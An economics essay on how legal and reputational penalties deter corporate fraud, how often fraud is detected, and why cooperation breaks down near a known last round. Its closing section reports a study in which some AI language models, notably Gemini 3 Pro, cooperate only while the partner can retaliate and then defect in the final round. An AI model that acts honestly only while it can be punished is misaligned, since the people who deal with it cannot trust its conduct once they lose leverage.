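Economists who follow Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime hold that the expected penalty for an offence, legal and reputational together, should equal the harm it does. Suppose an offence causes $10 million of harm and regulators catch one offender in four. Each offender caught should then face a total penalty of $40 million. If the firm cheated its customers and will lose $30 million in reputation, a fine of $10 million is enough. If it poisoned a river and its customers don't mind, the fine has to be the whole $40 million.

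The British regulator's fines did not come close to closing the gap. Firms that harmed customers or investors lost 2.62 percent of their value in total, while firms that harmed third parties paid fines of 0.19 percent and lost nothing else. The small fines may be fair if half of the firms that harmed third parties had only filed bad reports. In the United States, administrative fines for environmental offences averaged $10,181 in 1995, although courts could impose far more. Criminal cases from 1983 to 1993 led to $212 million in penalties and more than 388 years of prison sentences. Nearly all the proposals the US Sentencing Commission considered for environmental crimes set higher fines than for other business crimes, which suggests it saw a need for heavier fines, but it had not adopted any of the proposals by 1999.

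The burden may also be getting heavier. Brady and colleagues found that average legal penalties for environmental violations had risen over time but had fallen relative to the value of the firms that paid them. This does not prove that deterrence has weakened, because a fine deters when it exceeds what the firm saved by polluting, whatever the firm is worth. But the average penalty now takes a smaller share of shareholders' wealth, so they have less reason to ask managers about pollution.

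Fines also have limits. If the plating company is worth only $5 million, a $40 million fine deters it no more than a $5 million one, and the state may have to rely on inspectors or on prison for the managers. Unpredictable penalties also give managers little guidance. In 1999, Karpoff and colleagues could explain very little of the variation in the environmental penalties they studied, which were not reliably related to the type of violation or the size of the firm.

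Federal agencies can act on the victims' behalf by barring an offending company from government contracts or taking away its licence. Alexander and Arlen count this as a form of reputational sanction when the agencies aim it at firms likely to offend again. If the plating company sells to the navy, it could then lose that business for harming the fishermen. The threat doesn't work against a company that neither sells to the government nor needs a licence.

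Heavier fines might also make customers care more about misconduct. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that reputational penalties depend on legal ones, because people judge what kind of firm they are dealing with partly by the punishment it risked. A company that dumps waste when the usual fine is $10,000 may only be stingy, but one that does it when the fine is $40 million is reckless or badly run, which gives its customers and lenders reason to worry about their own dealings with it.

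After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Karpoff argued that the threat of reputational loss deters fraud better than tighter accounting rules would, and that large, arbitrary increases in criminal penalties can do harm by displacing reputational penalties. His argument depends on victims being able to stop dealing with the firm, so it does not extend to pollution, where his own studies found that legal penalties were the main deterrent.

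## Does the threat of a lost reputation deter misconduct?

Karpoff's argument about Enron concerns firms that have not yet cheated. He makes it more broadly in *Reputation and the Invisible Hand* (2013), a conference talk where he describes reputation as the main deterrent to financial misconduct and consumer fraud. Studies of share prices cannot settle whether he is right, because they measure what happens after misconduct is exposed. Regulators accused all 585 firms in the accounting study of keeping false accounts, so the threat of a lost reputation had already failed to deter them, and nobody has a list of the firms whose managers considered inflating profits but decided not to risk it.

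A large loss deters misconduct only if the people who might cheat think exposure is likely enough and expect to bear enough of the loss themselves. Many seem to think exposure is unlikely. In a 2013 survey by Dichev and co-authors, 60 percent of chief financial officers believed that firms misreport because they expect to get away with it.

### The break-even chance of exposure

The following sum is an illustration, not a description of any real firm. Suppose that false accounts raise a firm's value by $1 and that the firm keeps the dollar if nobody finds out. Exposure costs it the dollar and a further $3.08, the average that Karpoff and colleagues estimated. If p is the chance of exposure, the firm can expect to gain

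(1 − p) × $1 − p × $3.08,

which is positive whenever p is below 1/4.08, or about 24.5 percent.

Legal penalties made up only $0.36 of the $3.08. If the firm faced no other penalty, cheating would be profitable at any chance of exposure below 1/1.36, or 73.5 percent. In this illustration, the reputational penalty therefore changes whether cheating is profitable only when the chance of exposure is between 24.5 and 73.5 percent. Above that range legal penalties alone would be enough to deter it, and below it even the two penalties together are too small.

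The chance of exposure needed to deter cheating depends on the size of the penalty. If the further loss were only a third of $3.08, in line with de Batz and Kočenda's correction for publication bias, cheating would pay at any chance of exposure below 49 percent. That correction is probably too severe for accounting fraud.

### How often does cheating come to light?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate the frauds that nobody sees. When Enron collapsed in late 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, went down with it, and Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to look hard at the books they had inherited. So did journalists and short-sellers, investors who profit when a share falls. The three economists assumed that this scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, and that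 those firms had cheated no more often than anyone else's clients. Under these assumptions,

normal chance of detection = share of other firms exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed.

They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large firms. The share of firms that had to correct their accounts, leaving out clerical errors, was 0.34 times as high among the other firms as among the former Andersen clients. Their totals imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) and 117 of the other firms (4.9 percent) had to make such corrections. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that an auditor exposed, but there were only 21 of these and, by the same calculation, seven were at former Andersen clients. The ratio was 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud and 0.52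 for cases in the SEC's enforcement releases.

Dyck and colleagues trust the two accounting measures most, since new auditors were well placed to find that kind of misconduct. Combined, the two give a best estimate of 33 percent for the detection rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. At one in three, the firm in the illustration loses an average of 36 cents for each dollar of false value, so cheating does not pay. The bottom of the interval is almost exactly the break-even rate, as is the estimate of one quarter in a draft of the same paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2014).

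The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than others holds up fairly well. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, they looked no more dishonest than other firms in 1998–2000. In 2004–2006, after the panic had passed, they had about as many new corrections and SEC cases as other firms. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is harder to believe, so the three economists call their figure an upper bound. If the scrutiny missed more than about a quarter of the frauds, the normal chance of detection would fall below 24.5 percent.

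In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) arrive at a far lower figure. They estimate that regulators eventually sanction 3.5 percent of the firms that start misrepresenting their finances in ways regulators could punish. They trained statistical models to recognize the accounts of sanctioned firms, then applied them to listed American firms in general. Their main model implies that 22.3 percent of firms are committing such violations in an average year. Since a violation lasts 3.1 years on average, about 7.2 percent of firms must start one each year.

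At a rate of 3.5 percent, the firm in the illustration gains 86 cents on average from each dollar of false value. The method's weakness is that an honest firm's accounts can resemble a cheat's. Given one sanctioned firm and one other, the models rank the sanctioned one as more suspicious about 78 percent of the time, which is good but leaves room for many false suspicions. Even so, the firm would break even only if the rate reached 24.5 percent, which would require six out of seven suspects to be innocent.

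### Exposed or punished

Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41 percent of large firms misrepresent their accounts in an average year, which is more than Alawadhi and colleagues find. The estimates differ more than the findings behind them, mainly because the two studies define detection differently. Dyck and colleagues count a fraud as detected if an auditor, a lawsuit or a correction brings it to light, while Alawadhi and colleagues count it only if regulators punish it.

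Regulators punish few of the cases that become public. Between 2001 and 2014 the SEC issued an average of 54 enforcement releases a year about accounting, while shareholders filed 220 class actions. *The road not taken*, which compares the two kinds of case, cites evidence of geographic and political biases in the SEC's choices. Dyck and colleagues' own data show the same gap. Cases that led to an SEC release covered 2.6 percent of large firms in an average year, or about 6 percent of the 41 percent. This is a rough check because not all the firms in the releases are among the 41 percent, but the result is much closer to 3.5 percent than to 33.

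The break-even sum should use a chance and a loss that refer to the same event. The $3.08 comes from firms that regulators pursued, so it belongs with the low chance that regulators act. But firms that other people expose also lose something. Suppose one fraud in three comes to light, regulators punish 3.5 percent of all frauds, and the punished firms lose the full $3.08. Cheating then stops paying if the other exposed firms lose about $1.90 for each dollar of false value, on top of the dollar itself. That is possible, since the largest falls in the accounting cases came at the first bad news, before regulators had said anything. But those cases were serious enough for regulators to take up later, and a firm that quietly corrects its figures may lose much less.

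### A model of firms that weigh the risk

Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, modelled firms that choose whether to cheat and examined what happens when the penalty changes, instead of comparing an average gain with an average loss. They used data on 3,083 American firms from 2003 to 2019. Firms in the model overstate profits because investors give better terms to firms that look profitable. Each year, a firm that overstates its profits risks being caught. If it is caught, it pays a fine, pays more for outside finance because investors know it has lied, and cannot cheat again for about three years. The economists chose the model's settings so that the simulated firms matched 14 features of the real ones, such as how often firms had to correct deliberate misstatements.

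The best-fitting chance of detection is 2.1 percent a year. A firm that cheated for 4.6 years, the average length of the episodes that came to light, would run a total risk of about 9 percent, which is also well below the break-even level.

The reputational surcharge adds only 0.2 percent to the cost of outside finance. Yet when Celentano and colleagues removed it from the model, the share of firms that cheat rose by 33 percent, from about 49 to 65 percent of those free to do so. Removing the fine raised that share by 2.5 percent. In the model, then, a small but lasting stigma deters many firms that are nearly indifferent between cheating and not cheating, though about half of those free to cheat still do.

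Exposure in this model hurts a firm mostly because investors stop believing its false profits and price it on its real ones. This loss reverses false gains and is not a reputational penalty. The model leaves out customers and suppliers. After exposure, real firms raised outside money in 22 percent of years, compared with 29 percent for the simulated firms. The three economists suggest that lost trust among customers and suppliers may explain the gap, so they may have understated the reputational penalty. The model also requires a large share of firms to be cheating. Dividing the 0.8 percent of firm-years with a detection by the 2.1 percent chance of detection implies that 38 percent of firms are cheating at any time, and in the simulation the share is closer to half.

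### Who bears the loss

The illustration treats the firm as a single person who gains from the fraud and pays for it. In a large company, managers decide whether to cheat, while shareholders bear the fall in the share price. Some of them bought at the inflated price, and earlier shareholders who sold at that price came out ahead. Dyck and colleagues point out that managers who own little of the stock may break the law even when the company expects to lose by it. They also use an earlier estimate that a fraud costs the firm 11 percent of its equity value even if it is never discovered, because covering it up is expensive. If that is right, few of these frauds make sense for the company, however low the chance of detection.

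In the accounting study, the average loss was $397 million, of which a manager with half a percent of the shares would have borne about $2 million. A good year's bonus can exceed that. Directors run even less financial risk. Research cited in Shapira's *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* (2014) found only three outside directors who had paid damages from their own pockets in 25 years.

A companion study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), found that more than nine in ten managers whom regulators named as responsible for misrepresentation lost their jobs. For a manager, this is a much stronger threat than a fall in the share price, but it applies only to those whom regulators name. If regulators punish 3.5 percent of misrepresentations, a manager who starts one has roughly a 3 percent chance of losing the job this way. A manager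 who is about to report terrible results may run a bigger risk by telling the truth.

Losing the job may not cancel the gain either. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal studied the people behind major cases of misreporting since 2003, and compared their bonuses and their profits on shares and options with what they lost. Nearly 26 percent came out ahead even after being caught, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds cooking the books can pay off, caught or not*. In *Does Financial Reporting Misconduct Pay Off Even When Discovered?* (2020), the three researchers calculate that if the chance of detection were 31 percent, more than half of the people in their sample would have expected to gain from misreporting. That chance of detection is close to the one at which the illustrative firm stays honest. Everyone in the sample had cheated, so they probably had more to gain than most managers, and the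 results do not apply to managers in general.

Part of the loss can also fall on competitors. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during tests. Bachmann and co-authors studied car sales in the United States afterwards and found that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart sold fewer cars than they would have without the scandal. Some buyers who gave up on Volkswagen must have switched to these brands, but more avoided them, and the researchers attribute this mainly to a reputation for German engineering that all the firms shared. (Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, later settled American claims that its own diesels had cheated on emissions tests, so in its case the buyers were not entirely wrong.)

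A shared name weakens the restraint on each firm that uses it, because the others bear part of the loss from its misconduct. An honest firm also gains less from honesty, because it can lose customers through another firm's fraud. But sharing a name gives rivals a reason to watch each other, as the diamond dealers did.

### What courts and regulators tell the market

Detection rates can change, and the law affects how much outsiders learn about misconduct and how they interpret it. Shapira argues that the main effect of corporate law is to produce information, not to impose penalties. When bad news breaks, customers and lenders often cannot tell whether the fault lies with one rogue employee or the whole company. Without the law's help, he argues, they punish some firms too harshly and others too lightly. A lawsuit can force disclosure of what senior managers knew and when. This should make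 reputational penalties more accurate, and so give honest firms more to lose by cheating.

Shapira interviewed crisis consultants, lawyers and journalists, and analysed press coverage of a long shareholder lawsuit over Disney's payment to its departing president, Michael Ovitz. He concluded that the pleadings, the disclosure of documents and the trial could affect a company's reputation at least as much as the judgment. The judgment did Disney less harm than people had assumed, despite its harsh words. Judges may even help a company by blaming an executive who has already left, because the problem then appears to be gone. A single famous case can show how litigation affects reputation but not how often it does so. Shapira also found that journalists report only part of what comes out in court, and that companies try to distract them.

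In *Reputation Through Litigation*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Shapira responds to a proposal by the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell to abolish product liability for widely sold goods, partly because makers of such goods already have a reputation to protect. He argues that this reputation depends partly on the lawsuits, so it may protect customers less well without them. The Beech-Nut case supports him, since parents stopped buying the company's juice only when a grand jury told them what had been in it. Shapira also criticises the SEC for letting firms settle without admitting or denying anything. The agency gets a large fine quickly, the firm keeps the worst details private, and its customers and investors learn less than they would have from a trial.

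Prosecutors face a similar choice between making a firm plead guilty and signing a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they file charges but do not seek a conviction if the firm keeps its promises. Critics say that these agreements spare firms the stigma of a conviction. Alexander and Arlen disagree, because both kinds of settlement can contain the same charges, admitted facts and reforms. They also argue that a guilty plea does not signal that prosecutors know of something worse, because prosecutors choose between the two largely for other reasons, such as the harm a conviction would do to bystanders. Their argument is informal and they do not test it on share prices, but it fits with Shapira's complaint about SEC settlements without admissions, which leave out the facts that customers would use.

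A heavier fine can raise or lower the reputational penalty. In Iacobucci's model, obeying a rule costs careful firms less than careless ones. Customers want to deal with careful firms, and they judge whether a firm is careful by whether it obeys. Suppose obeying costs a careful firm $7 million and a careless one $12 million. Next year a firm will earn $10 million if customers know it is careful, $4 million if they know it is careless, and $7 million if they can't tell. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

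| Expected fine | Who obeys | Reputational cost of breaking the rule | Total cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | $3 million | $3 million |
| $5 million | Careful firms only | $6 million | $11 million |
| $10 million | Everybody | $3 million | $13 million |

With no fine, even careful firms break the rule, so customers learn little from a violation. At $5 million, only careless firms break it, so customers can tell the two kinds apart. At $10 million, every firm obeys, so customers can no longer identify careful firms by their obedience. A firm that broke the rule would then fall only from an average reputation to the worst one. The first $5 million of fines therefore adds $8 million to the total cost of an offence, while the second adds only $2 million. A regulator who assumed that the reputational penalty would stay at $6 million would overestimate how much the heavier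 fine adds to that cost, although in this example the heavier fine still makes every firm obey.

Customers cannot always see that a firm's accounts are false, because the firm can hide the offence. Iacobucci assumes that they always see whether a firm has obeyed the law, even when a court could not prove it. Alexander and Arlen note that a large reputational penalty can therefore weaken deterrence, by discouraging a firm from doing anything that might expose existing misconduct. Beech-Nut's quiet shipments abroad are an example. Prosecutors usually respond by going easier on firms that report themselves and cooperate, but they can reduce only the legal penalty, which in the accounting cases was much smaller than the reputational one. A firm has little reason to come forward unless it thinks exposure is likely anyway, or expects its customers and lenders to think better of it for confessing.

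## What happens when a firm no longer needs its reputation?

A firm loses little when its misconduct is exposed if it has no future trade at risk. Its owner may be about to retire, its lenders may be about to take it over, or its customers may have no other supplier. Game theorists study the simplest version of this problem, a relationship whose last day both sides know in advance.

### Working backwards from the last exchange

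Suppose the two merchants who swap goods by post agree to trade exactly ten times. As before, each earns 3 from an exchange if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns 5, and the partner gets 0.

On the tenth exchange neither merchant has later trade to protect, so both send rubbish. This is the last-round problem. On the ninth, each knows that the other will cheat next time whatever happens now, so honesty gains him nothing and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first. Each merchant earns 10 over the ten exchanges, when honest trade would have earned him 30.

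Game theorists call this argument backward induction. It works as well for a thousand exchanges as for ten, and the merchants cheat even if they value next year's gains as highly as today's. But the argument requires each merchant to be certain of the final date and certain that the other cares only about profit. Each must also be certain that the other is certain of both, and so on without end.

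A small gap in that knowledge can preserve honest trade. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper on games of uncertain length, cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

### A small chance of meeting an honest partner

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the final date certain but made players unsure of an opponent's character. They wanted to explain why people in laboratory experiments cooperated for at least part of such games and earned more than backward induction predicts.

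One merchant, Ben, thinks the other, Adam, is probably as self-interested as he is, but allows a small chance that Adam always plays tit for tat, sending good wares first and then copying whatever Ben did last time. If Adam does play tit for tat, Ben earns 30 by staying honest for all ten exchanges and only 14 by cheating throughout. If Adam instead sends rubbish from the start, Ben loses 1 by sending one honest parcel before he starts cheating too. Being honest until Adam cheats therefore beats constant cheating if the chance that Adam plays tit for tat is more than 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. With a hundred exchanges to come, a chance of about half a percent would be enough.

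Suppose that Adam is in fact self-interested. If he cheats once, Ben knows he is self-interested, and both cheat from then on. Adam would gain 2 immediately and lose 2 on every later exchange that would have been honest. While many exchanges remain, he does better to behave exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Ben learns nothing about his character from his good conduct. Near the end, too few exchanges remain to make honesty worthwhile, and honest dealing breaks down.

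Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. If the merchants traded a thousand times instead of five hundred, nearly all the extra exchanges would be honest. With the merchants' payoffs and a 5 percent chance of tit for tat, the proof guarantees Adam's good behaviour only while more than 122 exchanges remain, but cooperation should last much longer than that. The paper gives an example in which cheating should occur only in the last round.

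Ben does not need to have the doubt himself. Suppose he knows Adam is self-interested, but Adam is not sure whether Ben knows. Adam then keeps dealing honestly in the hope of deceiving Ben, and Ben pretends to believe Adam is honest because he also profits from the honest exchanges.

The kind of doubt matters, however. In another version of the model, each merchant suspects that the other simply enjoys honest dealing. They may then trade honestly until near the end, but they may also both cheat from the start. If only one of them is under this suspicion, both always cheat. The possibility of a tit-for-tat player has a stronger effect because he both rewards honesty and retaliates against cheating.

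The model also implies that a long honest record is weak evidence of how a merchant will behave at the end. A principled merchant and a calculating one have identical records until the calculating one decides the remaining trade is no longer worth protecting.

### How people play when they know the end

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. Their subjects played a series of ten-round games. Between the first game and the last, cooperation in the opening round rose from 36 to 86 percent, while cooperation in the final round fell from 14 percent to zero.

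Other experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether people learn to cooperate or to cheat in such games. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analysed data from five of them, on 340 subjects, and reported a new experiment with students at New York University. The new experiment had an "easy" game and a "difficult" one. In both games, two players who cooperated earned 51 points each, and two who cheated earned 39 each. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 63 in the easy game and left the partner 22. In the difficult game the figures were 87 and 5. Each pair knew whether it would play four or eight rounds. The students then changed partners and began again, 20 or 30 times in all.

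The table shows how often they cooperated from the sixteenth game onwards. Its second column, calculated with a formula from the paper, gives the same kind of threshold as Ben's 1 in 17. For cooperating until cheated to look better than always cheating, a player must believe there is at least this chance that the partner will also cooperate until cheated.

| Game | Chance needed | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
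|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Backward induction predicts zeros in the last two columns. This is nearly right for the final round but badly wrong for the opening round, except perhaps in the difficult four-round game.

The two middle rows count against the common explanation that people cannot reason backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game needed the same degree of trust, although the longer game requires twice as many steps of reasoning. Over the whole experiment, first-round cooperation in the two games did not differ significantly. A longer game seems to encourage honesty mainly because it makes trust more valuable, while a player who trusts the wrong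 partner still loses only one round.

At first, many of the students switched back and forth between cooperating and cheating. With practice they settled on cooperating until some chosen round and cheating from then on, which raised cooperation early in the game. Then they began to cheat earlier, as each tried to act before the other. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. The students learned these two things at different speeds, which explains why earlier experiments seemed to conflict.

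The process was slow. In simulations of a thousand games, using a learning model fitted to each student, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game could remain above 80 percent. In the other three games it soon fell below 10 percent.

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people recruited online played an average of 375 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays, more than in any earlier experiment. For about a week, players began cheating earlier and earlier in each game, but then the timing settled. Most ended up cooperating until one of the last few rounds. But 36 of the 94 kept cooperating for as long as their partners did in at least 80 percent of their games, and they earned clearly less than the others as a result.

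These 36 players are close to the committed type in Kreps and colleagues' model, except that they made up nearly 40 percent of the group rather than a tiny minority. Their presence gave the others a reason to stay honest for most of each game. But the stakes were small, averaging $4.47 a session, and a person who will give up a few cents to honor a stranger's trust may not give up a business to do so.

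### Firms close to failure

A real firm rarely knows its last day, but its managers may see that the end has become more likely. If the risk of failure cuts the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5, the firm in the earlier detection example stays honest only if its customers have at least a 67 percent chance of catching it each period, up from 7.4 percent.

Debt makes the problem worse, because the owners of a limited company cannot lose more than they have invested. The firm in that example was worth 27 if it stayed honest and could gain 2 by cheating once. Suppose it owes its lenders 26. The owners then have only 1 to lose, so they profit from cheating if they can pay themselves the 2 before customers find out. The cheating destroys a business worth 27, and the lenders bear most of the loss.

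Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, used a formal model to show that debt can sometimes make a firm's promise of high quality less believable and so reduce the firm's value. Customers who expect an indebted seller to reduce quality can offer lower prices before they have received any bad goods. However, debt may strengthen the promise of quality at firms whose assets would fetch a high price in liquidation.

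The model in *Product Market Efficiency* suggests the opposite. In it, a firm that secretly lowers quality cuts its costs at once while its revenue stays the same. If the firm is financed with short-term claims, outside investors capture most of that gain, so the people running the firm have little reason to cheat. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a firm that depends on outside finance will treat its customers worse.

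Airlines offer a good test because they publish how often they lose bags and run late. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, compared both measures and fares with the airlines' finances. They treated quality as a choice between cash today and revenue later. Service got worse when an airline was in financial distress, but was better in bankruptcy than in the distress that preceded it. This fits the theory, since American bankruptcy law lets an airline hold off its creditors and keep flying, so it again has future revenue to protect.

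Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Because bad products can also cause debt, they looked at two shocks that cut the cash flow of whole industries through no fault of any particular firm. They also found more recalls among firms that happened to have more debt falling due when the financial crisis began.

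Neither study shows that managers decided to exploit their customers. An airline short of money may have too few baggage handlers, and a manufacturer may postpone repairs to its machines. Customers suffer the same loss whether or not managers intended it, but the threat of losing customers works only on managers who can afford to respond.

### Sellers who plan to leave

A seller who has decided to quit knows better than a failing firm when it will stop trading. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010) tracked eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave the site, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

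The theory predicts the last finding if sellers stop caring about their ratings. Bad luck or poor service may also have led to complaints that drove the sellers out. Both probably happened, and the order of events alone cannot show how many sellers planned to cheat as they left.

Darknet markets provide a clearer example. These are websites, mostly for illegal drugs, that buyers and sellers use through software that hides their identities. Buyers cannot sue a seller who sends nothing, so many markets hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. This keeps sellers honest, but it leaves the anonymous people who run the site holding a great deal of money. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the leading market, shut it down and disappeared with their users' bitcoin, which press reports valued at about $12 million.

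If an illegal online market charges 4 percent commission and always holds the money from two weeks of sales, it holds the equivalent of fifty weeks of commission. Operators who expect the police to close the site sooner than that would make more by stealing the money, even if they have run the site honestly until then. The same calculation applies to a lawful marketplace, but its owners can be identified and a court can make them give the money back.

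V. Bhaskar, Robin Linacre and Stephen Machin examined more than 1.5 million sales on such sites in *The economic functioning of online drugs markets* (2019). Few deals received bad ratings, and sellers who did receive them lost sales and often left the market, so drug sellers faced much the same restraint as sellers on eBay. After Evolution closed, other sites soon replaced it, and buyers and sellers were not deterred from trading online. One theft does not seem to frighten customers away from the markets that follow, which helps the next operators who want to steal and disappear.

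### Changing the name

A firm with a bad record can also stay in the same trade under a different name. This is expensive in Shapiro's model, because buyers pay a newcomer only what the worst product is worth. But some customers are much less careful, especially if they need help in a hurry and have never hired anyone in the trade.

In *Names and Reputations*, Ryan McDevitt (2011) found that Illinois plumbing firms with a record of complaints were more likely to change their names than firms with good records, which tended to keep theirs.

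His later paper, *"A" Business by Any Other Name* (2014), found that plumbing firms whose names began with an A or a number, and so came first in an alphabetical directory, received five times as many complaints on average as other firms. They also charged higher prices. A firm that gets its customers by being listed first depends less on people who remember it, so it has less to lose by treating customers badly or by changing its name.

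The diamond dealers' entry rules made it harder for cheats to return this way, but they also burdened honest newcomers.

### Customers who cannot leave

Some companies can expect to stay in business for a long time but have customers who cannot leave. Households in England cannot choose who takes away their sewage, because each region has one company. Ofwat, the industry's regulator, concluded in 2019 that Southern Water had misreported the performance of its sewage works between 2010 and 2017. Staff had arranged for no wastewater to be flowing when samples were due, so that failing works would not be tested.

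The company agreed to pay a £3 million fine and return £123 million to customers through their bills. In 2021 a court fined it a further £90 million for 6,971 illegal sewage discharges. However angry its customers were, they had to keep paying it unless they moved house.

Southern Water still depended on lenders and investors, who could take their money elsewhere. But lenders care whether a company will repay them, and a monopoly can reliably repay its debts while serving its customers badly. The legal penalty had to replace the loss of customers that restrains companies in a competitive trade. It came years after the misconduct began, and only after officials had uncovered what no household could have seen.

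### Selling the name and finding the next job

A business can outlast its owner's career, so an owner who can sell the firm's name when he retires has a reason to protect its reputation until the sale.

In the juice example, a good name was worth $8 for each case sold in a year, and a year of selling fake juice would also save $8 a case. A retiring owner who sells 100,000 cases a year and closes the business can make an extra $800,000 by filling his last year's jars with syrup, and he loses nothing. If he could sell the name for its full value of $800,000, he would lose that sale by cheating and gain nothing overall, the same as an owner who meant to stay. Any higher premium gives both of them a reason to be honest.

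Steven Tadelis modelled this trade in names in *What's in a Name?* (1999). He assumed that customers do not see when a business changes hands, just as diners rarely know when a restaurant has a new owner. Buyers will then pay for a name with a good record, even when everybody knows that trading will end on a certain date. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), he found that owners near retirement have as much reason to work hard as young ones, provided they can sell their firm's name.

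The same trade makes a good name less informative. Tadelis found no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names, so some customers who trust an old name will be dealing with a bad new owner. The threat also depends on the cheating being discovered before the sale. Had Nestlé sold Beech-Nut in 1981, before outsiders knew about the juice, it might well have received the price of an honest company. A buyer may be no better than the customers at detecting cheating.

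Managers usually cannot sell the firm's name, but most of them need another job, and a fraud in the firm's final months could ruin their chances of getting one. Most of the managers whom regulators named in the accounting cases did lose their jobs. The threat is weaker for a manager who is about to retire, or whose part in the fraud nobody can trace. The people who ran Evolution could escape it easily because they had worked under false names and were free to apply for their next jobs under their real ones.

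## Do today's AI agents behave better when they will meet again?

Researchers now give large language models the kind of ten-round game that Andreoni and Miller gave their laboratory subjects. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Each round, the experimenter sends the model the rules, the payoffs and a record of both players' choices, and the model replies with its next choice. Some models cooperate until the last round and then cheat. Others mostly keep cooperating to the end with partners who cooperate with them, and a few cheat from the first round.

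### Ten rounds with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The basic prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the two merchants' trade, with 3 each for an honest exchange and 5 for cheating an honest partner. Affonso told the models in the prompt that the game lasts ten rounds, and labelled the options with arbitrary letters such as J and F so that the word "cooperate" could not influence their choices.

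The table shows how often three of the models cooperated. The figures combine results from the prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, such as ones in which players pay into a common fund.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
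| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | under 2.7% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds, and never in the tenth. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points. Defecting only in the last round earns 32, because the partner has no chance to reply. Defecting from round nine earns 30 again, because the partner retaliates in round ten. A player who cares only about points and expects a tit-for-tat partner should therefore cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which is close to what Gemini 3 Pro did.

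The model was honest only while its partner could still respond to cheating, so it seems to have used reputation as a tool. Affonso compares this pattern with the calculating players in Kreps and colleagues' model. The text that the Gemini 3 models wrote while deciding also changed. It frequently mentioned "trust" and "reputation" up to round nine, then shifted to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten.

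Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. It cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 percent typical of people. The other 43 percent may include little endgame cheating, because the model nearly always copied its partner's last move. If about 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round nine, it would reach 57 percent by treating round ten like any other. The model may be disposed to repay good treatment, as the 36 steadfast players among Mao and colleagues' 94 were, or it may have failed to work out that nobody could punish it in round ten. Affonso leans towards the first explanation, because the model wrote about fairness and mutual benefit even at the end, but accepts that the experiment cannot exclude the second. An experimenter could distinguish between the two by asking the model, just before the last round, which choice earns more points.

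If Opus 4.6 is honest by disposition, it will stay honest without the prospect of future trade. If it merely overlooked the chance to cheat in the last round, a better reasoner with the same goals might take it. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, cheated from the start, and so gave up the gains from nine more rounds with any partner who would have reciprocated.

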